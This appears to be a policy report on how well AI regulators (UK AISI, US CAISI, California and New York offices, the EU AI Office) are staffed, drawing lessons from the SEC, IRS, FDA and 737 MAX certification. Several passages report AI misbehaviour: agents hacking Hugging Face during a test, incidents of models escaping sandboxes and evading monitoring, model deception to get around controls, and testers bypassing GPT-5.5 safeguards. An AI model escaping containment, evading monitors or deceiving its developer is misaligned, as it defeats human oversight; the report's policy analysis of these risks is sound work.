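On November 29, AISI's two directors sent the Prime Minister a four-page warning, which the government published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they said they believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

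The letter also contains a measurement that bears on AISI's own workload. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. A doubling every eight months makes tasks almost three times as long after a year:

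2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

A doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long:

2^(12 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.3

A test that separates strong models from weak ones today will therefore become too easy much sooner, and its replacement will take longer to build because the tasks are longer. AISI could need more engineers just to keep measuring models as well as it does now. In May its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, told The New York Times that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with institutions such as governments.

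Burnham responded on November 30 with *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by him, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The proposed principles include open reporting of risks and incidents and checks by independent experts. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

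The announcement lists no new powers for AISI. It contains a request for companies to be transparent and an offer of AISI's help with independent evaluation. It also mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share is unknown. More money would help AISI keep its tests up to date, but it would have made no difference in September.

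A law may still follow. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In September, the science committee's chair had asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident (House of Commons). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours, but it is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers, so it would not give AISI any testing rights. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that the timetable could change sharply.

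### Federal testing in the United States

CAISI (now officially CAISSI) tests models under voluntary agreements. A separate classified scheme gives the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. In practice, the White House has become more important than either arrangement suggests, as its request about AISI showed.

President Trump's new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents with their models, after the president repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. It is unclear which law would allow a penalty for companies that do not report.

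Four days later, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and to the White House science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted CAISI to have the budget and technical expertise to keep pace, and CAISI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently. They also wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or acted unexpectedly.

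CAISI could not handle such a load alone. Roll Call reported that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. If it tested 13 models a year, AISI's average, and did nothing else, it would have less than $800,000 for each. The national laboratories are a sensible addition because they already have supercomputers, secure buildings and staff with clearances for work on nuclear and biological threats. They would still need people who know how to elicit a model's capabilities.

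The US government has the easiest access to frontier models but one of the smallest dedicated testing centres. AISI has been in nearly the opposite position, with a larger testing team but harder access. Early access is much less useful without enough staff to use it, because a reviewer with 30 days and few staff may approve a model simply because nothing alarming turned up in that time.

### State offices in California and New York

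California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, whose main experience is with fires, floods and earthquakes. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also give the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

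New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its new office will sit in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already enforces cybersecurity rules. The law appears to let the department recover the office's costs from large developers, so the office may have steadier funding than California's agency, which has to fit the work into the state budget. Neither law sets a staffing level.

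A department needs few people to receive reports, but it needs staff who understand how frontier models fail to judge whether a report is complete. Neither department has much history of employing such staff. Illinois will rely on independent auditors instead.

The July incident also shows how legal definitions can limit a well-staffed office. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in a test designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident qualifies.

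The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state evidently does not need a testing laboratory to sue a frontier developer, but to win, it will need technical experts, on staff or hired, to help explain to a court what adequate safeguards would have been.

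## What other regulators show about staff and results

Digital regulators have finished too few cases for anyone to measure what an extra investigator achieves. The US securities, tax and drug regulators have handled thousands of cases over several decades, and researchers have compared their workloads, budgets and staff numbers with their results. More staff and shorter backlogs were generally associated with more enforcement and faster decisions. The drug regulator's history also suggests that speed targets can make rushed decisions more likely.

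### Backlogs at the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US financial markets, partly through regional offices. In *Wearing out the Watchdog*, Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024) asked whether a busy office investigates less. Outsiders had struggled to study this because SEC investigations are confidential. The researchers used a newly available dataset with the opening and closing dates of all investigations the SEC had closed since 2000 to count how many each office had open at any time.

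They then looked at companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had corrected results already published. Restatements tend to attract the SEC's attention, so they provide a list of possible cases that doesn't depend on which ones the SEC pursued. No such list exists for platforms or AI developers.

The professors' own summary of an earlier version, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021), gives the size of the effects. When an office's backlog was one standard deviation above average (a fairly ordinary busy period), the SEC was 10.4% less likely to investigate a restatement. Once it had opened an investigation, a similar increase in backlog made an enforcement action 19.4% less likely. Together, these imply that a restatement was about 28% less likely to end in enforcement:

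1 − (0.896 × 0.806) ≈ 0.28

Busy offices still opened cases on the SEC's declared priorities of revenue reporting and insider selling, but they neglected the restatements that had cost shareholders the most, which take longer to investigate. They were also less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the government. The investigations they did open lasted longer and led to smaller penalties, and private lawsuits did not make up for the weaker enforcement. There was modest evidence that companies that escaped investigation in busy periods had worse accounts afterwards.

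The study's main weakness is that backlogs do not arise at random. An office may have many open cases because the cases are unusually hard or because its managers are slow to close them, and either could also reduce new investigations. The study also measures workload instead of staff, so it does not show how many investigators a legislature should fund.

A change of leadership can affect the number of cases a regulator files more than a backlog does. The SEC filed 362 cases in the first half of fiscal year 2025 and 144 in the second, a fall of 60% (Morgan and Zaccaro, *Is Regulation by Enforcement Dead Under Atkins?*, 2025). Brattle Group's *Evidence of SEC Enforcement Activity Around SEC Leadership Changes* (2025) dates the start of the slowdown to February 2025, just after the change of president. The SEC had also lost staff, but the fall was probably too steep for that to be the main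 cause. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025) cites four decades of data in which accounting cases typically decline in a new administration's first year, because new directors take time to set priorities.

### Budgets at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can measure its results by the unpaid tax its audits bring in, a measure most regulators lack. In *How do IRS Resources Affect the Corporate Audit Process?* (2019), Nessa and colleagues used confidential audit data to test how the agency's resources affected its audits of publicly traded corporations. When the IRS had more resources, it was more likely to conclude that a company owed extra tax, and it proposed larger amounts.

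The researchers estimated that an extra $13.7 billion in resources would have brought in $34.3 billion from these companies, or about $2.50 for each extra dollar. Accounts of the study disagree on the period, but this doesn't change the return per dollar. 24/7 Wall St.'s *IRS Budget Cuts Cost $34 Billion in Lost US Tax Revenue* (2019) gives 2000 to 2010, while *Study Suggests Need for Higher IRS Budget* (2019) gives 2002 to 2014.

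Erin Towery, one of Nessa's co-authors, told CBS News' *IRS budgets cuts costing the feds billions of dollars* that total revenue fell after IRS budget cuts, mostly because the agency audited fewer tax returns. Supporters of budget cuts argue that they force the IRS to be more efficient. The Tax Policy Center's *Effects of Recent Reductions in the Internal Revenue Service's Appropriations* explains that there is some logic to this, because an agency short of money should drop its least promising audits first, so the average return on the rest should rise.

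The IRS does not seem to have become better at choosing cases either. As its enforcement funding declined, a growing share of its audits of big businesses ended with no change to the tax bill, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Too Many IRS Audits of Big Businesses Result In No Change*. The IRS surveyed its staff and found no definitive reason. Outside experts, including Towery, blamed the tight budget and the loss of staff needed to find errors in complicated returns.

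This evidence is also observational. The IRS has only one budget each year, so changes in tax law or company profits could distort the estimate. Because the study covers only large corporations, the $2.50 return may not apply to other taxpayers. The return would probably also shrink as the agency worked through its best remaining cases.

### Staff numbers at the drug regulator

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, in return for meeting target review times. Approvals became faster, and critics suspected that the industry was buying lenient treatment.

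*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues, 2003) tested whether the source of the money mattered or only the number of staff it paid for. The study used 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 to estimate how the chance of approval at each point in a review varied with staff numbers. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. Federal money had paid for rapid growth in staff for about five years before the fees began, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The article quotes Mark Fendrick, one of the study's senior authors: "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people."

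The figure of 3.3 months is imprecise. In the technical notes to *Commands and Estimates*, Carpenter reports results from about 2.4 to 6 months per 100 staff, depending on the statistical model. He also warns that the effect of staff cannot be separated from that of other changes at the same time.

The same notes imply that a 1% increase in staff cut the median approval time by between 1.4% and 3.1%. That is surprisingly large, since 1% more people can do only about 1% more work. Other reforms in the same years may have inflated the estimate, but queues offer another explanation. In a simple model where cases arrive at random and wait their turn, the average time to finish one is:

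average time in years = 1 ÷ (cases the team can finish per year − cases that arrive per year)

Suppose a team can finish 100 cases a year and receives 95. The average case takes 2.4 months. If the team hires 10% more staff and can finish 110, the average falls to 0.8 months, a cut of two-thirds. Extra staff therefore help most when a team is close to its limit, and little when it has time to spare.

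The economist Mary Olson disagrees with Carpenter about the fees. Her 2004 study allowed for changes in staff and workload and still found that the fee programme cut average review times by 34%, according to Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. But her results also suggest that capacity matters, because reviews took longer when the FDA had more work. In *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, an article for a general audience, Olson emphasises that the programme made the agency dependent on industry for part of its income.

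Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies that tested how anything other than clinical evidence influenced drug approvals. Carpenter led five and Olson three, often with overlapping data, so it remains uncertain how much credit belongs to staff and how much to fees. The FDA cut about 3,500 posts in April 2025, according to the medical article *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. This may provide a better test, because the effects of a sudden cut are easier to separate from other trends than those of gradual growth. However, some of the heaviest losses were in a division that provides drug information and does not review applications.

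### What speed targets did to drug approvals

In 2008 the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. No law required this, but Congress linked renewal of the agency's fees to its performance, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If the FDA had missed the targets, it could have lost tens of millions of dollars for staff.

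Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared the later safety of drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with that of other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline later received a "black box" warning (the most serious kind on a label) or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

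These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably. Approval dates also weren't assigned at random, and drugs that reviewers approve just before the deadline may be riskier to begin with.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten in 1997, the surge in approvals moved with it. It is hard to explain that shift without the deadline.

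The follow-up also found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. It suggests that reviewers under time pressure neglect the last stages of a review, such as writing warnings and planning how to manage risks. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, re-examined the question with cleaned data and other control variables and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his employer had an interest in the answer, but the small number of safety problems makes the objection plausible. It is well established that deadlines affect the timing of approvals, but whether they also affect safety is disputed.

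A different research team found some support for the safety effect by studying a different kind of deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the EU and East Asia granted almost 19% of their approvals in December. No formal target explains this, and the FDA's fiscal year ends in September. December drugs in the United States and the EU had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, and the problem was worse in years with a bigger December surge.

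Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to get a lax review. Adverse-effect reports are an imperfect measure of safety because popular drugs generate more of them, but the result held in the United States after the economists adjusted for market size. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug earlier, so their findings do not show that faster approval was harmful overall.

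A deadline without a penalty may achieve little. A 2010 law gives the SEC 180 days to act after it formally warns a company of possible charges. ThinkAdvisor's *The Endless Wells Notice Limbo* (2026) reports that courts treat this limit as an internal instruction that companies cannot enforce, and that some cases stay open for years. The EU's new 15-month limit for cross-border data protection cases looks more like the SEC's deadline than the FDA's, because an authority that misses it faces little penalty.

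### Fees and the industry's influence

Fees supplied over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal year 2025, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026). Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates privately with the industry over how to use the money. The agency also holds public meetings, but of the 54 attendees the researchers checked for the latest completed round, 45 had ties to drug companies.

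*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which compares the American and EU drug regulators, cites research suggesting that these repeated negotiations increased the industry's influence and led the FDA to accept weaker clinical evidence. There is less evidence that the fees led to better treatment for particular companies. Carpenter's 2003 study found no sign that larger or more politically active firms gained more from the fee law, and Olson found that a firm's characteristics mattered less after the law took effect. If the fees caused a problem, they probably did so by weakening the standards that applied to every company.

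The Commission's fee for supervising large platforms avoids the riskiest features of the American system because the companies do not negotiate how the money is used and the fee does not come with speed targets. A levy on AI developers could copy that design. Letting developers renegotiate the levy every few years would be a mistake, particularly if jobs at the regulator depended on testing models quickly.

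### What applies to platforms and AI

The SEC finding on neglected cases applies best to digital and AI regulators. An overstretched team in any field has a reason to take quick cases and put off slow ones, even when the slow ones matter more. Europe's data protection authorities and the Commission's DSA team have both shown signs of this. Bonsall and his co-authors recommend moving investigators to offices with large backlogs. The Commission and Ofcom can move investigators between teams, but moving them between Europe's separate national data protection authorities is harder.

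The FDA's experience with adding staff applies mainly to routine work. Drug applications follow a standard format, so a new reviewer can soon shorten the queue. Personal data complaints, missing age checks and AI incident reports are routine enough for extra staff to have much the same effect. Extra staff would help less with the first case on addictive design or on a model that escapes from a test, because nobody yet knows exactly what the law requires there.

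These regulators' numbers cannot be applied directly to the AI Office. The FDA's drug centre had about 1,300 staff on average during the 2003 study, so adding 100 people meant an increase of about 8%. For the AI Office's safety unit, an 8% increase is three people, and adding 100 would more than triple its size. The IRS return of $2.50 per dollar is no guide either, because a fine is a penalty, not a debt the company already owed.

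Digital regulators also supervise far fewer companies. The SEC oversees thousands, so a backlog lowers the chance that it will investigate any one of them. The Commission supervises about two dozen very large services, so each is likely to get some attention even if the team is small. A staff shortage is more likely to make that attention superficial.

Regulators can save time by supervising the same few companies repeatedly. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs and concluded that large firms got faster approvals partly because the FDA knew them from earlier applications. Engineers who have tested several models from one developer should likewise need less time for the next, if they stay in the job. They may also become too trusting, and the drug study does not show how often that happens.

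A drug's molecule stays the same throughout a review, but an AI developer may release a new model before a regulator has finished examining the old one. A three-month delay therefore matters more in AI, which strengthens the case for enough staff and some kind of time limit. Drug companies also have a reason to want a well-staffed FDA, because they lose sales while they wait for approval. A platform under investigation can usually keep operating and may benefit from delay.

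The FDA's experience with deadlines is most relevant to testing before release, where developers also want a quick answer. The US early-access scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a model, far less than the FDA's six to ten months with a drug. If officials judge testers mainly by whether they finish on time, some will probably stop testing too early. Drug regulators collect reports of harm after approval, which let researchers check whether rushed decisions were worse. AI testers will need a similar record of what each model does after release, and the incident reports that California and New York require could be the start of one.

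## Auditors, expert panels and AI tools as substitutes for staff

A regulator can get more done without hiring if companies pay for audits, outside experts contribute their time or AI does some of the reading and testing. These substitutes add working hours more easily than judgment, so someone at the regulator still has to notice when an auditor, a contractor or an AI tool is wrong. The US aviation regulator failed to notice mistakes in time when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed.

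| Substitute | Who does the work | Who pays | Skill the regulator still needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private audits | Accounting firms, specialist evaluators | The audited company | Recognising a weak audit | The auditor goes easy on its client or checks only paperwork |
| Delegated certification | The manufacturer's own engineers | The manufacturer | Knowing which checks to keep | Important changes never reach the regulator |
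| Scientific panel | Researchers, part-time | The Commission, sometimes national governments | Turning advice into a case | Too few hours, ties to industry |
| Contractors and seconded staff | Consultancies, agencies, other public bodies | The regulator, often from company fees | Specifying the work and defending the results | Knowledge leaves with the people |
| Shared testing | Institutes in other countries | Each government | Repeating and interpreting a test | Everyone has the same blind spots |
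| AI tools | Models, with staff checking | The regulator | Finding the model's mistakes | Nobody looks for what the model missed |

### Audits that companies pay for

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties, including the duty to assess and reduce risks, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform sends the report to the Commission and publishes a version that may leave out confidential material.

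The DSA sets rules to keep auditors independent. A firm cannot audit a platform if it has sold that platform other services related to the audited matters in the past year. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid it from a central fund and rechecked some of its readings. Those auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories then cut their pollution.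 The risks of a recommendation algorithm are harder to measure than pollution, so a lenient platform auditor would be harder to catch.

The first DSA audits came out in late 2024, most of them from the large accounting firms. By then the Commission had opened most of the 19 proceedings it counted up to the end of 2025, so the audits cannot have prompted those cases. They may still save time in later cases if the DSA team has people who can judge how thorough an audit is.

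### The Illinois audit law

Illinois will apply a similar model to AI, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes the same comparison. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says it is the only AI law in the United States with this requirement.

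The auditor must have employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The final report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and name everyone who worked on it.

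The auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models. The developer sets its own risk thresholds in that framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass by sticking to them. The audit provisions do not require the auditor to test a model.

The state may also see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access, but the same redactions apply. The law gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report, though its drafters evidently expected the state to hold some, since it exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation,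 but there is no penalty for an auditor that misses something.

Illinois could hire people to question these reports, since the law makes large developers pay the agency's costs of administering it. It is less certain that there will be enough competent auditors. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the field had roughly a year and a half to build the expertise.

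Other governments are considering ways to vet auditors. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the US government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. AISI would need a wider mandate, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. Licensing gives a regulator less to check, because it checks each auditor instead of every model, but the staff who do this need to know at least as much as the auditors.

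### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated to Boeing much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Boeing employees checked on the FAA's behalf that designs met the rules, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. An FAA office of a little over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees, about one official for every 35.

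Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the function to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 investigation by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS had gone to separate groups in fragments, and that the FAA did not understand the function well enough to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

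The House transportation committee put more weight on Boeing's conduct in its September 2020 report. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions, so keeping more of the work in-house would not have fully solved the problem.

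These findings give little support for simply adding staff. A larger office would have had more time to follow the design, but some FAA staff already knew about the change to MCAS, and that knowledge did not reach the right colleagues. The failure combined too little expertise in the oversight office, poor communication inside the FAA and a company with reasons to keep quiet.

### The case for delegation

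Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation and do all the work itself. The FAA was defending its own system, so it had a reason to quote a high figure. But even a fraction of those employees would be hard to recruit, because the engineers who know a new aircraft best work for its manufacturer.

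The FAA had relied on delegation for decades, and US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. After the MAX crashes, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reviewed the system and recommended in January 2020 that the FAA keep and improve it. FAA engineers might have made the same mistake as Boeing's, because the FAA's own guidance allowed the kind of assumptions about how quickly pilots would react that the National Transportation Safety Board criticised.

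In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, and banned managers from interfering with their work.

The aviation record is a weaker argument for delegating AI safety checks, because aircraft engineers had detailed standards and decades of accident investigations to work from, while frontier AI has neither. Delegation works best for routine checks with an agreed right answer, and MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was dangerous partly because it was new.

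AI testers already face a similar problem with late changes. SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risks, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outer layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused one category of harmful request, although versions with full safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and SecureBio was able to test it before the release.

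AISI had less success with GPT-5.5. It found a way around the model's safeguards, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An outside test of an early version is of little use if the company then changes the product and nobody tests it again. Regulators could require developers to report every late change and allow time for a retest.

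### The AI Act's scientific panel

The AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. They advise on which models pose systemic risks, help to develop tests and support national authorities that ask for help. The AI Act requires members to be independent of AI providers, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The Commission pays them, and member states that use them may have to pay the same rate.

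The panel's most unusual power is the qualified alert. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or belongs in the systemic-risk category, it can send the AI Office a reasoned warning. The Office may then demand information or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The panel cannot itself compel a developer to do anything, and must ask the Commission to request any information it needs. An alert therefore creates work for the AI safety unit, whose 40 or so people must read it, check the evidence and decide whether to open a case.

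Part-time experts supply little working time. If each of the 60 gave ten days a year, the total would be fewer than three full-time staff:

(60 × 10 days) ÷ 220 working days ≈ 2.7 FTE

The panel is more useful for supplying rare knowledge than for handling large amounts of work. A small unit cannot employ a specialist in every danger, but it can consult one briefly. The independence rule narrows the choice, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for a developer or recently did. Industry can give its views through a separate advisory forum, which also includes startups, academics and civil society, according to the European Commission.

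### Contractors, secondments and shared work

The European Commission's DSA team relies heavily on outsiders. In 2025 it spent €3.41 million on IT experts and €138,000 on agency workers, according to the Commission. Together with its nine technical support contracts, this came to €7.1 million, equal to a third of what the platforms' fees paid for the team's own staff. The money spent on IT experts would have covered the average cost of about 27 contract agents.

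Hiring 27 people instead would not have been equivalent. The IT experts mostly built and maintained databases and systems for exchanging documents with platforms, work that comes in bursts and that a contractor can do well. Investigations are harder to outsource because the investigator may need to explain a measurement to a court years later. The 12 agency workers had profiles closer to those of investigators, but spending on each averaged only €11,500, so they can have stayed a few months at most.

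National experts on loan from member states bring knowledge of national regulators and take what they learn back home, but each costs the Commission slightly more than a contract agent. Secondment also does not increase the number of specialists in Europe, so if a national coordinator with two data scientists lends one to Brussels, its own cases slow down.

Countries can make better use of scarce staff by sharing tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and several already use AISI's testing software. One institute can write a test that others rerun, and a country with few engineers could specialise in tests in its own language or for one kind of risk. The partners must still be able to tell whether a low score means a safe model or a broken test. If they all use the same test, they will all miss the same problems, and a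 developer that learns what is in it can train a model to pass.

### What AI can already do for a supervisor

Reading is the most obvious use. Suppose a platform answers a request for information with 100,000 pages. At two minutes a page, people would need about 3,300 hours, roughly two full working years. A model charging $5 per million tokens could read them, at 700 tokens a page, for about the price of a good office chair:

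100,000 × 700 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 = $350

Now suppose that 200 of those pages matter, and that the model flags 95% of them along with 1% of the rest. Staff would receive 190 useful pages and about 1,000 useless ones. They could check them all in 40 hours, far less time than reading every page would take. But the model would miss ten important pages, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged pages would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them, so the regulator would probably never learn what it had overlooked.

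Models can also check for omissions if someone thinks to ask. For example, a model could have compared X's risk reports with a list of X's products and shown that Grok was missing from the reports.

AI models are also good at finding security flaws. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a practice company network whose designers had reviewed its security and planted no weaknesses. Both models found a way through. A supervisor could use such a model to check whether a developer's test environment is closed. But AISI ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a supervisor would probably need permission from the model's developer to do the same.

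Models have also become good at research where success can be measured with a number. On eight AI research tasks in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by human experts. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced all of them significantly.

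Everyday office work is less tidy than benchmark tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. A regulator's work is probably more like those tasks than like a benchmark.

### How well models judge safety plans

Supervisors of frontier AI must often judge a plan before there are results to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. All the other models performed at about the level of chance.

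Even the 60% is imprecise. Its standard error is about five percentage points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.05

The true figure could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it in a November rerun. Models had meanwhile improved quickly at many other things, so this kind of judgment does not seem to improve automatically with general progress.

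Some of the mistakes would worry a regulator. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. If a company knew that a model would read its safety framework, it could write one that repeats the regulator's questions and contains little else.

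The human figure also calls for caution. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and when they first rated proposals alone, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by having pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements, then keeping only cases where one was strongly confident and saw a large difference in quality. So experts are much better than models at clear cases, but nobody has shown that they are reliable at close ones. A regulator that hires two specialists may gain more by having them debate a decision than by splitting the files between them.

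A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* did not give the researchers or the models a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and tools. The proposals were also research ideas written by an AI model, not compliance documents from a company, so the result is only a rough guide to how well a model would assess a safety framework. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a model alone for that assessment.

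### Relying on the companies' own models

The best AI tools come from companies that AI regulators supervise, and so does most of the evidence on which tools to trust. TASTE, for example, was partly Anthropic's work, though its results were hardly favorable to Anthropic's models.

A supplier can raise its price, change a model without notice or withdraw it, and the White House's request in September showed that a foreign government can also interfere with access. Confidentiality is another problem, because a case file may contain the business secrets of the supplier's competitors or the regulator's plans for investigating the supplier. Running an open-weight model on government computers would solve most of these problems, but the regulator would have to use a somewhat weaker model and employ engineers to maintain it.

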